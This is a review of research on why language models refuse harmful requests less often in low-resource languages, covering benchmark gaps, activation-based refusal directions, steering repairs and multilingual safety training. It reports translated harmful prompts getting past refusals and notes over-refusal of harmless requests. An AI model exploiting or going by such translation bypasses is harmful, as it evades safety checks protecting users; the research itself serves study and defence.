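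A large τ means that a request becomes unusually hard to handle safely in a given language. Among the 100 largest values, theft had the highest average of any category with more than a few entries, at 4.0. Fraud, property crime and weapons averaged 2.7 or 2.8, and discrimination averaged 2.2. The researchers conclude that the gaps are concentrated in concrete, physical harms, and cite earlier evidence that models transfer physical concepts between languages less well than abstract ones.

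The result for theft depends heavily on one request. Seven of the 18 theft entries are versions of a request about stealing a car, with τ between 5.0 and 8.6. Without them, the average for theft falls to about 2.1, slightly below the average for discrimination. The result for weapons depends less on a single request, but the differences between most categories are small.

Overall, translation quality explains only about 1% of the variance in τ. This figure comes from automated quality scores, which agreed only weakly with native speakers' ratings, but those ratings, which covered Chinese, Thai and Bengali, were even more weakly related to τ. Fragmentation into tokens doesn't explain τ either, since the number of tokens a translation needed, relative to English, had almost no correlation with it. Language and type of harm together account for about 8% of the variance, so most of the variation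 is specific to individual requests.

These results concern only τ. If poor translation or fragmentation made all requests in a language harder to handle safely, the effect would appear in γ.

A few bad translations do affect the results. Native speakers rated 945 of the MultiJail translations and found 40 poor or unintelligible and another 66 with noticeable problems, 11% in total. Six of the poor ones were among the 50 largest gaps, compared with about two expected by chance. In Bengali, the request about stealing a car became one about warming it up, and a request about selling drugs became one about selling medicine. In Chinese, a request about drugging someone's drink became one about secretly drinking it. When a mistranslation makes a request look innocent, a model may answer it and have the answer counted as a safety failure.

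Some MultiJail requests are also fairly harmless in English. GPT-5.2 rated how harmful each of the 315 requests looked and put 45 of them (14%) in the two most harmless categories. One is a request for help stopping criminals from using the writer's own credit card details. A model that refuses is scored as safe, although it has failed someone trying to avoid fraud. These requests didn't have larger values of τ, so they are more of a problem for the overall rates, including those in the many later studies that reuse MultiJail.

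Cultural differences might explain some of the remaining gaps. Native speakers examined 30 requests that had very large gaps despite perfect translations, and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12 of them. Some mentioned things specific to the United States, such as Social Security numbers or the FBI. Five of the 12 also came across differently, for instance as less threatening or more formal. But the sample is small, and it is hard to know whether 12 is a lot because native speakers did not examine requests with ordinary gaps for comparison. Tests that native speakers write from the start are a better way to study this.

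### When a model doesn't understand the request

Misunderstood requests had little effect on Grok's rates in the Stanford study, but they were widespread in a later test in Yoruba. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 400 harmful requests in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. Native speakers judged separately whether each answer was harmful and whether it showed the model had understood the request. The results below come from 120 answers per model in each language.

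| Model | Harmful, English | Harmful, Yoruba | Refused, Yoruba | Understood, English | Understood, Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 18% | 41% | 1% | 50% | 72% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16% | 31% | 0% | 74% | 31% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13% | 6% | 55% | 98% | 92% |
| Qwen3 32B | 13% | 1% | 1% | 99% | 8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34% | 11% | 0% | 82% | 8% |
| Aya 101 | 60% | 25% | 0% | 68% | 28% |

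Four of the six models have a negative safety gap in Yoruba, but only Gemini's looks like real safety. Gemini understood nearly all the requests and refused more than half. Qwen3 has the lowest harmful-answer rate in the table, but it understood only about ten of its 120 Yoruba requests, refused about one and gave one harmful answer. That is too little evidence to tell much about how safe it would be if it knew Yoruba.

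Qwen3's results in Nigerian Pidgin, which shares much of its vocabulary with English, are more informative. The model understood 87% of those requests and gave harmful answers to 28%, more than twice its English rate. Measured by the safety gap, it was 15 points less safe in Pidgin than in English, but 12 points safer than in English when tested in a language it mostly didn't understand.

Training a model on a language doesn't guarantee that the model can use it. Cohere trained Aya 101 on 101 languages, including Yoruba, but the model understood only 28% of the Yoruba requests. Some of its answers repeated a greeting over and over.

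The comprehension scores also have problems. Annotators scored GPT-4o Mini as understanding fewer requests in English than in Yoruba, which is hard to believe. It refused 47% of the English requests, and the annotators may have marked many short refusals as showing no understanding. Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to 11% of the Yoruba requests but was scored as understanding only 8%, so some of the harmful answers must have come without understanding. The model sometimes repeated the request word for word, which could reproduce an insult.

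Smaller models appear to have this problem more often. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) reports an automated audit of 200 Chinese and Hindi answers that an earlier grader had judged harmless. The answers came from four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. Genuine refusals made up 40% of them. In another 51.5%, the model either objected to the language or failed to produce a usable answer, and the audit classed most of the rest as at least partly harmful. Among larger and closed models, genuine refusals made up 70% to 91% of the non-harmful answers, depending on the language. Chinese has plenty of data, so the problem is not confined to languages with little.

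One remedy is to change the scoring, as *AfriGuard* (2026) does. Its rubric gives a low safety score to an answer that is harmless only because it is incoherent, irrelevant or in the wrong language. This prevents a model from looking safe because it is incompetent, but it also gives useless and dangerous answers similar scores, even though they have very different consequences for the person asking.

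*TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026) separates the causes of failure. It classifies answers in English and seven African languages as harmful, refused or deflected. Deflected answers neither help nor refuse, often because the model has misunderstood. GPT-4.1 labelled the answers, and native speakers checked a sample.

| Model | Harmful, English | Harmful, African languages | Refused, English | Refused, African languages | Deflected, English | Deflected, African languages |
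|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 39.9% | 38.1% | 56.3% | 17.8% | 3.8% | 44.1% |
| Grok-4 | 23.1% | 9.0% | 72.1% | 78.7% | 4.8% | 12.3% |
| Grok-4.3 | 17.9% | 11.6% | 78.7% | 78.1% | 3.4% | 10.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.9% | 32.6% | 81.0% | 43.4% | 5.0% | 24% |

GPT-3.5 has almost no safety gap here, but its refusals fell by more than two thirds and deflections took their place. Claude Haiku 4.5 has the usual gap, which is large in its case. Both Grok models gave fewer harmful answers in the African languages, as the Stanford results would suggest. Grok-4 refused more often, which accounts for nearly half of its improvement. Grok-4.3 refused about as often as in English, so its whole improvement comes from deflected answers. It may have understood less, or understood and answered vaguely. Akinode and colleagues also found that the model judge agreed less with native speakers in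 lower-resource languages, so the distinction between deflected and harmful answers is least reliable there.

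## What happens inside a model when refusal fails in another language

A model that refuses a harmful request in English but answers it in Yoruba may not have detected the harm in the Yoruba version, or it may have detected the harm but still not refused. The answer looks the same either way, but in the first case the model has to learn more Yoruba, while in the second it may need only a small adjustment. To tell the two cases apart, researchers have measured what happens inside models, and four studies from 2025 and 2026 reached results that seem to conflict.

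### Scoring harmfulness from activations

A language model processes text through a series of layers, about 30 to 40 in most of the models these studies used. At each layer, it represents every token as a list of several thousand numbers, called activations, which carry information about the text so far, such as its language and topic. Researchers usually take the activations at the end of the request, by which point the model has processed all of it.

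To find where information about harm lies, they run many harmful and many harmless requests through the model and average the activations of each group at one layer. The harmfulness direction is the difference between the two averages, scaled to a length of 1:

v = (μ_harmful − μ_harmless) / ‖μ_harmful − μ_harmless‖

The harmfulness score of a request x is the product of its activations h(x) and this direction, multiplied number by number and added up:

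s(x) = h(x) · v

Suppose each activation had only two numbers, averaging (5, 5) for harmful requests and (2, 1) for harmless ones. The difference is (3, 4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives v = (0.6, 0.8). The average harmful request scores 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7, and the average harmless one scores 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. Some papers call v the refusal direction because it also affects refusal.

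Now suppose the model refuses any request that scores above 4.5, halfway between the two English averages. The scores below are invented, for the same six requests in English and in a low-resource language:

| Request | Score in English | Score in the other language |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful 1 | 6 | 3.2 |
| Harmful 2 | 7 | 3.3 |
| Harmful 3 | 8 | 3.4 |
| Harmless 1 | 1 | 2.7 |
| Harmless 2 | 2 | 2.8 |
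| Harmless 3 | 3 | 2.9 |

The model refuses all three harmful requests in English and none in the other language. Yet every harmful request in that language still scores higher than every harmless one, so a threshold of 3.05 would sort all six correctly. The model has the information it needs, but its threshold is too high for that language. If the harmful and harmless scores overlapped completely, no threshold would help. A real model has no explicit threshold, but refusal generally becomes more likely as the score rises, so this example is a fair approximation.

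### Parallel directions and poor separation

*Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025; a different group from the one behind XSafety) compared these directions in 14 languages. The researchers took harmful requests from AdvBench and two similar English collections, and harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. They then used Google Translate to translate all of these into 13 other languages. Two of the other three studies are based on the resulting dataset, PolyRefuse.

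The group computed a refusal direction for each language and found that the directions were nearly parallel. Altering even the direction computed from English alone changes refusal across languages. The models therefore seem to go from detecting harm to refusing in largely the same way across languages, which makes it harder to explain why they refused so much less in Yoruba.

Wang and colleagues attribute the failure to poor separation between harmful and harmless requests in the model's activations. When they plotted the activations, the harmful requests that a model had answered lay between the harmful requests it had refused and the harmless ones. They also calculated a silhouette score, which compares each request's distance from its own group with its distance from the other group. A score near 1 means the groups are distinct, and a score near 0 means they overlap.

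| Model | Not refused, English | Not refused, German | Not refused, Yoruba | Separation, English | Separation, German | Separation, Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.9% | 3.5% | 82.9% | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.6% | 13.5% | 74.0% | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.4% | 1.4% | 56.6% | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.23 |

Every model separates harmful from harmless requests best in English, as the explanation predicts. But Llama and Qwen separate them better in Yoruba than in German, even though Llama refuses nearly everything harmful in German. Poor separation may explain why a model answers one request and refuses another in the same language, but it doesn't explain well why refusal is so much worse in Yoruba than in German.

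The Yoruba rates also overstate the danger. Wang and colleagues had each answer translated into English and labelled by a safety classifier as a refusal or as compliance, and an incoherent answer can count as compliance. Anyanwu and colleagues found that when Llama 3.1 8B fails to refuse a Yoruba request, it usually still gives no harmful answer.

### Scores too low for a refusal

Two groups can be distinct and still lie in the wrong place, as in the invented example. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) argue in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* that this usually happens. They extended PolyRefuse to 23 languages and tested the same three models. Averaged over the models, the refusal rate for harmful requests was 87.9% in ten high-resource languages, 78.9% in seven medium-resource ones and 43.9% in six low-resource ones (Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer,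 Sinhala and Yoruba). The models refused about 10% of harmless requests in the low-resource group.

They computed a single direction from the ten high-resource languages and used it to score requests in all 23. Their main measure was the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The AUC was above 0.85 in most languages, and even the worst low-resource results were far above chance. But harmful requests scored lower in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones, so fewer reached the range that usually leads to a refusal. They could often choose a better threshold for a new language with only one or two labelled examples each of harmful and harmless requests in that language.

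Refusal rates differed widely between models. In the low-resource languages, Gemma refused 70.3% of harmful requests, compared with 32.5% for Llama and 28.8% for Qwen. In Amharic, Gemma refused 72.7% and Qwen only 4.4%. In Yoruba, Qwen refused harmless requests almost as often as harmful ones (39.8% compared with 43.5%).

Refusal rates also depend heavily on who or what grades the answers. Both groups sent the same Yoruba translations to Gemma, but Wang and colleagues reported that it failed to refuse 56.6% of the harmful ones, while Aziz and colleagues reported 33.4%. When Aziz and colleagues replaced their model judge, GPT-4o-mini, with a safety classifier called PolyGuard, Llama's refusal rate in Korean rose from 50.5% to 95.6%. Human graders checked 600 answers in the six low-resource languages and agreed with GPT-4o-mini on 92.5% of them, so the drop in those languages is probably real,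 though its exact size is uncertain. The AUC avoids this problem because it is calculated from the labels of the requests and doesn't use the answers.

### A repair with 64 labelled examples

If the information is already in the model, a repair should be able to use it without retraining. Aziz and colleagues trained a small classifier on activations from the high-resource languages and added 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in the target language. When the classifier flags a request as harmful, the system raises the request's harmfulness score to a level typical of harmful requests in high-resource languages. When the classifier labels a request harmless, the system makes refusal less likely. This method leaves the model's parameters unchanged. Other repairs retrain the model. For example, the one in *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) updates a small set of internal pathways that languages share.

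The measure of success is selectivity, the refusal rate for harmful requests minus the refusal rate for harmless ones, in percentage points. A model that refuses everything therefore scores zero.

| Model | No repair | Repair with high-resource data only | Repair with 32 + 32 target-language examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 60.1 | 75.6 | 79.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.3 | 38.6 | 42.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26.6 | 19.0 | 41.5 |
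| Average | 34.0 | 44.4 | 54.5 |

With the target-language examples, the models refused 67.2% of harmful requests, up from 43.9%, and 12.7% of harmless ones, up from 9.9%. The examples were essential for Llama, because without them the repair made it less selective than before. Two earlier methods, CAST and AdaSteer, reached 33.6 and 6.8 with the same data. CAST was no better overall than leaving the models unchanged, and AdaSteer was far worse because it made them refuse more than half of the harmless requests.

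The repair also worked on a separate test in Indonesian and three regional languages of Indonesia, where it raised the refusal rate from 6–16%, depending on the model, to 60–89%. Those figures cover only harmful requests, so they don't show whether the repair also made the models refuse more harmless ones.

Aziz and colleagues report that the repair did not reduce general ability, which they measured with multiple-choice questions in four of the six languages. Scores changed by about a point at most. But scores before the repair were only between 23% and 35% on questions with four options, where guessing gives 25%. The models had little measurable ability to lose, and such low scores are a reason to doubt that the models understood many of the requests.

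In Gemma, 94% of the remaining failures were harmful requests that the classifier had missed, while in Qwen, 68% were harmful requests that the classifier had flagged but Qwen still did not refuse after the adjustment. Amharic was the extreme case, where the classifier flagged 83.6% of the harmful requests but Qwen refused only about 32%. Some of these Amharic failures may show only that Qwen cannot write a usable sentence in the language, rather than that it failed to act on detected harm, because the judge also counted garbled answers as failures to refuse.

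### Languages with little of the English signal

*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (Oppong, Sahil and colleagues, 2026), a study of four African languages, came to nearly the opposite conclusion. The researchers started with Do-Not-Answer, an English collection of questions that a safe model should decline. They translated it into Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili with Google Translate, and native speakers corrected the results. The native speakers then wrote a localized prompt for each question, with the same harmful intent but phrasing, idioms and references natural to their communities. Comparing the two versions shows whether local wording weakens the signal further.

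The study's main measure is how much of the English signal remains in other languages. For each language, Oppong and colleagues calculated how far apart the average activations of harmful requests and harmless texts were along the English direction, as a percentage of the gap in English. A negative percentage means that harmful requests scored lower than harmless texts. In each cell below, the first figure is for corrected translations and the second is for localized prompts.

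| Language | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twi | 5.8% / 4.9% | 3.7% / 2.4% | 8.6% / 6.6% |
| Hausa | −1.6% / −3.7% | −0.6% / −2.9% | 1.0% / −2.2% |
| Amharic | −7.4% / −7.6% | 2.1% / 1.9% | −1.2% / 0.5% |
| Swahili | 27.3% / 27.7% | −7.4% / −7.7% | −1.1% / −2.3% |

Only Swahili in Llama kept more than 10% of the English signal. Localization made little difference, at most about three points, although it weakened the signal in Hausa and Twi in all three models. The signal in the corrected translations was already so weak that local wording could hardly reduce it further, so the test is weak evidence of how much localization would matter in a language with a strong signal.

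The harmless texts seriously weaken this comparison because they came from unrelated datasets that differed between languages, such as a general collection of English–Twi translations for Twi. The gap between harmful and harmless averages therefore includes differences in source and style, which could hide a real harm signal. Twi also kept more of the signal than Hausa in every model, which is odd because Twi has very little text online.

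Oppong and colleagues also estimated how likely the models were to begin an answer with a phrase from a list of standard refusals. The probability averaged about 1% for both versions of the prompts, and about 0.2% in Swahili. Aziz and colleagues found that Qwen refused 23% of harmful requests in Swahili and Llama refused 39%. The two studies used different requests, and many of those in Do-Not-Answer are milder, but a fixed list of phrases probably also misses many refusals.

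Native speakers who read the answers found repetition, switches into other languages and, in Qwen's Amharic, badly corrupted script. The paper cites a Swahili answer from Mistral as a clear case of a model understanding a harmful request and complying anyway. But the note printed beside that answer records only "limited understanding" of the request.

Resource level alone doesn't determine how much of the signal carries over. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik to PolyRefuse and tested a larger, 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen. The classes in this table come from Joshi and colleagues, and class 5 languages have the most data.

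| Language | Class | Harmful requests not refused | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 5 | 4.9% | 0.356 |
| Belarusian | 3 | 24.7% | 0.169 |
| Yoruba | 2 | 61.5% | 0.085 |
| Bashkir | 1 | 87.9% | 0.046 |
| Tajik | 1 | 92.0% | 0.065 |

The Belarusian direction was nearly parallel to the English one, and strengthening the English signal reduced the share of unrefused harmful requests in Belarusian to 1%. The same change still left 41% unrefused in Bashkir and 43% in Tajik.

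These results fit the poor-separation explanation better than the original ones did, because the languages with the worst separation also have the fewest refusals. But Yoruba's separation score is 0.085 here and was 0.29 in the smaller Qwen, so it varies a lot between two versions of the same model.

Belarusian probably benefits from its closeness to Russian, since the two share most of their alphabet. Tajik is just as close to Persian but is written in Cyrillic. The smaller Qwen refused 67% of harmful requests in Persian in the test by Aziz and colleagues, whereas the larger one refused only 8% in Tajik. A well-resourced related language may therefore help little if it uses another script, although the two figures came from different graders. Translation could also play a part. Ivanova checked the translations using Russian, Turkish and Farsi, and had the least confidence in the Bashkir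 ones.

The similarity between directions also depends on the layer where they are measured. At the layer Ivanova used for English, the Bashkir direction had almost nothing in common with the English one. It was much closer several layers later, and the Tajik direction was much closer several layers earlier. A measurement at one layer can therefore miss a signal present at another, and the percentages from Oppong and colleagues all come from layer 16.

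### How much of the disagreement is real

The findings conflict partly because the two methods measure different things. In the invented example, the average harmful and harmless scores are 5 points apart in English and 0.5 apart in the other language. Oppong and colleagues' method would show that only 10% of the English signal remains, while Aziz and colleagues' method would give a perfect AUC of 1 because the harmful and harmless scores still don't overlap.

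This cannot explain the negative percentages. They mean that harmful requests scored lower than harmless ones on average, which is unlikely when the AUC is well above 0.5. Both groups tested Llama and Qwen in Amharic and Swahili, and three of those four results from Oppong and colleagues are negative. The comparison by Aziz and colleagues is more convincing here because their harmless requests were translations of the same originals in every language, and because they chose the layer in each model where the direction most affected refusal.

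Their test may have been too easy, though, because the harmless requests were everyday instructions that also differed from the harmful ones in topic. A model could tell a request for a recipe from one for a weapon by a few alarming words. *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (2026) checked this in nine languages with a classifier trained on English activations. When harmless requests that resemble harmful ones replaced the everyday instructions, the AUC fell by less than 0.04 in high-resource languages but by 0.20 to 0.42 in low-resource ones. So in low-resource languages, the classifier may often be responding to suspicious topics when it appears to detect harm.

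That would also weaken the case for the repair, whose effect on harmless requests was measured only with everyday instructions. A person asking in Khmer how to get rid of rats safely might be refused. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found that similar classifiers flagged 29% to 42% of harmless requests that sounded harmful, and that a threshold chosen on one dataset did not work well on another.

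The benchmark in *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) suggests that both kinds of failure occur, in different languages. It pairs each of 385 harmful requests with a harmless one of the same structure and length, and translates the pairs into 17 languages. The paper tests Llama, Qwen and the multilingual model Aya-Expanse, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters. In Turkish, Indonesian, Hindi and Swahili, a classifier trained on activations in the same language could still separate harmful requests from harmless ones, with an AUC of at least 0.85. Yet refusal rates were often low, and Qwen failed to refuse 96% of the harmful requests in Swahili. In Yoruba and Zulu, the AUC fell close to chance in the later layers, so the harm signal had broken down.

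Even these pairs differ in a few words, which a classifier can learn, so the AUC in the middle group may be somewhat inflated. The collapse in Yoruba and Zulu is harder to dismiss, because it happened even though the classifier could use those word differences.

Small models may not understand many of these requests. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* asked models to summarise in English the aim of harmful requests. Four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, including Llama-3.1-8B, succeeded for 99.2% of the English requests, but for only 10.0% to 48.4% in Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole, depending on the language. A model that can't summarise a request is unlikely to judge reliably whether it is harmful, although a few recognisable words could still raise the score enough to distinguish the harmful request from a request for a recipe.

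Most plausibly, a model often detects harm in languages it handles fairly well, but too weakly to trigger a refusal. A better threshold or a stronger harm signal can help in those languages. In languages the model barely handles, the signal is unreliable, and the model must first learn the language better. The title of Aziz and colleagues' paper is therefore too sweeping, as is Oppong and colleagues' claim that their results refute a shared representation of harm.

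How well refusal holds up in a given language depends on the model. Gemma's refusal rate in Amharic was more than 16 times Qwen's on the same requests. In *When Safety Speaks a Language*, Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026) broke activations down into narrower features and looked for those linked to safety and those linked to the language of the request. The two kinds overlapped considerably in Llama and Qwen but were largely separate in Gemma, so safety behaviour in Gemma may depend less on the language. This might help to explain the difference in Amharic, but none of the eight languages they studied was low-resource, and nobody has tested whether the same pattern holds in Amharic.

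### What small open models leave unanswered

All the studies that compared directions used open models, because reading activations requires access to a model's internals. These models had 7 to 14 billion parameters and were mostly released in 2024. Larger models understand more. On the test that asked for summaries of harmful requests, the larger and closed models succeeded between 60.1% and 94.7% of the time in the four lower-resource languages. Failures to detect harm should become rarer as comprehension improves, which would leave weak or unused signals as the main cause of the remaining gaps. This is a reasonable guess that no published measurement of a leading model has confirmed.

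Oppong and colleagues also point out that no open model of this size has had explicit safety training in African languages, so their results cannot show how such training would affect the harm signal.

The repair has a similar limit because it requires access to the model's activations. Developers could use it on their own models, and so could anyone who runs an open model. A hospital or bank that pays to use a closed model would lack that access, so it would have to rely on the developer or put a separate safety classifier in front of the model.

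## How far safety training in one language carries over to others

Because most safety data is in English, speakers of other languages depend on cross-lingual transfer, in which a behaviour trained in one language carries over to languages not used in the training. Two papers from 2024 report results that seem to conflict on how well this works. In one, safety training helped low-resource languages much less than high-resource ones. In the other, training in English alone made models' writing less toxic in 17 languages. Since then, researchers have mostly tried to improve the transfer by changing a model's weights, or parameters.

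### Two results from 2024

In *The Language Barrier*, Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2, which had no prior safety training, on English safety examples and machine translations of them into four other high-resource languages and five low-resource ones (Hausa, Igbo, Kamba, Mongolian and Urdu). They then added reinforcement learning with a reward model, a separate model that learns from human preferences how to score answers. For comparison, they tested Llama 2 Chat, Meta's safety-trained version. The table gives the share of answers that were harmful, leaving out irrelevant ones.

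| Training | High-resource, before and after | Low-resource, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on translated examples | 77.4% → 57.4% | 80.4% → 70.6% |
| The same, then reinforcement learning | 77.4% → 66.0% | 80.4% → 78.0% |
| Meta's own training | 77.4% → 35.6% | 80.4% → 57.0% |

The best-known figures from this paper are reductions of about 45% in high-resource languages and 20% in low-resource ones. *LSR* (Faruna, 2026), a small test of refusal in four West African languages, quotes them but credits them to Deng and colleagues. Both figures are percentage points, and they describe Meta's model rather than the one Shen and colleagues trained. The high-resource figure is also too high. The drop from 77.4% to 35.6% is 41.8 points, but Shen and colleagues report 44.8, which seems to have been calculated from 80.4%, the low-resource starting point. The low-resource drop is 23.4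 points, so the difference between the groups is about 18 points, rather than the 25 implied by the quoted figures.

Meta has not said which languages its safety data covered, so we can't tell from its model what equal safety training in every language would do. The group's own fine-tuning is a better test. It improved safety by 20.0 points in high-resource languages, about twice the 9.8-point gain in low-resource languages.

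The harmful shares exclude irrelevant answers, which became less common after Meta's training. The average share of relevant answers rose from 33.0% to 90.8% in high-resource languages, but only from 24.8% to 36.8% in low-resource ones. Multiplying these averages by the harmful shares gives a rough harmful-answer rate over all requests, which rose from about 26% to 32% in high-resource languages and from 20% to 21% in low-resource ones. The rate rose because the chat model gave many more relevant answers, even though a larger share of them were refusals.

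Reinforcement learning undid much of the benefit of fine-tuning, and the reward model is a likely reason. It picked the better of two answers 63.3% of the time in high-resource languages and 49.4% in low-resource ones, where guessing would give 50%. Shen and colleagues trace this to a lack of pretraining text. Their evidence is that a version of Llama 2 with extra multilingual pretraining ended up 2.4 points less harmful after the same fine-tuning. But the improvement was equal in high- and low-resource languages, so the gap between them stayed the same. Poor machine translation of the training examples could also explain why the reward model learned nothing in Kamba.

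In *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, Li, Yong and Bach (2024) trained models on 24,576 English prompts, each paired with a toxic and a non-toxic continuation. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the non-toxic continuation more likely relative to the toxic one, without a reward model. They then gave the models about 1,000 provocative text openings in each of 17 languages, generated 25 continuations of 20 tokens for each opening, and scored them with Perspective API, an automated toxicity rater. The chance that at least one of the 25 continuations was toxic fell from 46.8% to 3.9% for mGPT, a small multilingual model, and from 64.2% to 20.1% for Llama 3 8B.

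The group also found that 36 of mGPT's 196,608 neurons made toxic words more likely in several languages at once. English training reduced the activity of these neurons in all the languages. Turning them down by hand, without any training, cut average toxicity from 0.175 to 0.032 on a scale from 0 to 1. English training also made the writing somewhat less fluent and the larger models' continuations less varied.

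The two results are compatible. To make a continuation less toxic, a model only has to make certain words less likely, and the same few neurons can do that in many languages. To refuse, it has to identify what the user wants, classify it as harmful and switch to a different kind of reply, which is probably why refusal transfers less well. The languages tested also differed. Li and colleagues tested no low-resource languages because Perspective API doesn't cover them. Even among their 17 languages, toxicity in mGPT fell least in Hindi, Korean and Czech. It tended to fall more in languages where the model was better at matching sentences to their English translations (correlation 0.73).

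### Adding safety data in more languages

The most direct fix is to add more languages to the safety data. *The Multilingual Alignment Prism* (2024) was an early attempt at this, and it aimed to cover both harms recognised everywhere and harms specific to one place. Native speakers write the best examples, but they are expensive to recruit, and few projects have recruited them for many low-resource languages.

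The largest recent attempt, *How I Aligned Your Model* from a team at ETH Zurich, automates the creation of multilingual safety data. The team turned 2,000 harmful English requests into templates with blanks, then had a language model translate the templates and fill the blanks, sometimes with local groups or events. Filling the same blanks with innocent terms produced matching harmless requests. The data covers 44 languages, including English. The team fine-tuned models on refusals and helpful answers, mixed with a much larger amount of general instruction data, then applied DPO to pairs built from the models' own answers. The harmful-answer rates below are averages over 59 languages other than English. MMLU tests general knowledge and GSM8K tests school mathematics, both in English.

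| Model | Harmful-answer rate | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.9% → 2.0% | 72.0 → 63.6 | 84.0 → 68.5 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 21.5% → 2.9% | 67.1 → 62.3 | 83.0 → 76.2 |
| Apertus-8B | 10.3% → 1.4% | 61.6 → 61.7 | 63.3 → 51.4 |

A loss of 15 points in mathematics is a serious drawback for a general assistant. The team suspects that the general instruction data caused it, rather than the safety examples. Pretrained versions of Olmo and Qwen3.5 that received only the safety data improved on GSM8K, which gives this explanation some support.

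The evaluation included 16 languages that were absent from the training data, and the harmful-answer rate fell almost as far in these as in the languages with training data. In Llama, it fell from 16.0% to 2.1% in the absent languages and from 16.0% to 2.0% in the others. This is the best evidence so far that refusal can transfer. However, some of the 16 are very close to languages in the training set, such as Bosnian to Croatian and Serbian, or Galician to Portuguese. Hausa has no such relative in the training set, and Apertus's harmful-answer rate in Hausa fell only from 11.1% to 6.9%.

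*Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) provides refusal data in 12 European languages. The ETH team retested a Llama-3.1-8B model trained on this data, and it gave no harmful answers to the MultiJail requests in Bengali, Swahili or Javanese. Safety training in European languages may therefore carry over to quite distant languages. But the original Llama gave harmful answers to only 4.3% of the requests in those three languages, according to the same model judge, so there was little room to improve. A model that refused every request would also give no harmful answers.

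More training data isn't always better. Lemofouet and colleagues describe a Hindi project in which 40,000 filtered examples worked at least as well as 200,000 unfiltered ones. In another project, open models were trained on refusals from OpenAI's o1-mini. Without filtering, vague refusals in the data raised the models' rate of harmful answers by up to 16.6 points. For models that reason before answering, the language of the reasoning may also matter. Al Sahili found in *Multilingual Safety Alignment Is Not "Just Translate the Prompt"* that safety examples with translated reasoning worked better than English-only training, but this is weak evidence from a five-week course project.

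### Matching the reward gap in English

Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, use the model's own behaviour in English as the target for other languages. They start with a harmful request, a safe answer and an unsafe answer, and compare how likely the model is to produce each one. The comparison uses the average log-probability per token and is called the reward gap:

G = log P(safe answer) / (tokens in safe answer) − log P(unsafe answer) / (tokens in unsafe answer)

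A large gap means that the model strongly prefers the safe answer. On 100 translated requests, Llama-3.1-8B had an average gap of 1.58 in English, 0.29 in Korean and only 0.05 in Swahili. Its harmful-answer rates were 9%, 50% and 57%. The training minimises this quantity, averaged over all the pairs:

L = (β · G_target − G_English)² + ‖h − h_original‖²

G_target is the gap in the language being trained, and β is a scaling constant. G_English comes from a frozen copy of the original model, so it stays fixed. The second term penalises changes to how the model processes English. In it, h is the model's activation at the end of the English request, and h_original is the same activation in the frozen copy.

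Here is an invented pair of answers in English and Swahili, with β = 1:

| | Safe answer | Unsafe answer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, frozen copy | −8 over 10 tokens = −0.80 | −48 over 20 tokens = −2.40 | 1.60 |
| Swahili, before training | −40 over 20 tokens = −2.00 | −82 over 40 tokens = −2.05 | 0.05 |
| Swahili, after some training | −30 over 20 tokens = −1.50 | −108 over 40 tokens = −2.70 | 1.20 |

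In English, the model gives each token of the safe answer about five times the probability of a token in the unsafe one (e^1.60 ≈ 5). In Swahili, the two probabilities are almost equal (e^0.05 ≈ 1.05). As the Swahili value rises from 0.05 to 1.20, the first term of L falls from (0.05 − 1.60)² = 2.40 to (1.20 − 1.60)² = 0.16. If the English activation meanwhile moves from (1.0, 2.0) to (1.1, 1.8), the second term is 0.1² + 0.2² = 0.05, and the total is 0.21.

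Dividing by length is essential. Without it, the gap in this example before training would be 40 in English and 42 in Swahili. The Swahili gap would be that large only because the unsafe answer is long, and there would be nothing for the method to fix. When Zhao and colleagues removed this step, the average harmful-answer rate after training was 45.1%, higher than in the original model.

They trained on 100 English pairs and machine translations of these into six languages, then tested the model on MultiJail:

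| Llama-3.1-8B | English | Chinese | Korean | Arabic | Bengali | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 14.6% | 20.3% | 52.4% | 16.8% | 49.5% | 37.8% |
| DPO on the same pairs | 6.4% | 3.2% | 15.9% | 2.5% | 22.9% | 37.1% |
| MPO | 2.2% | 1.0% | 4.8% | 1.9% | 12.4% | 10.8% |

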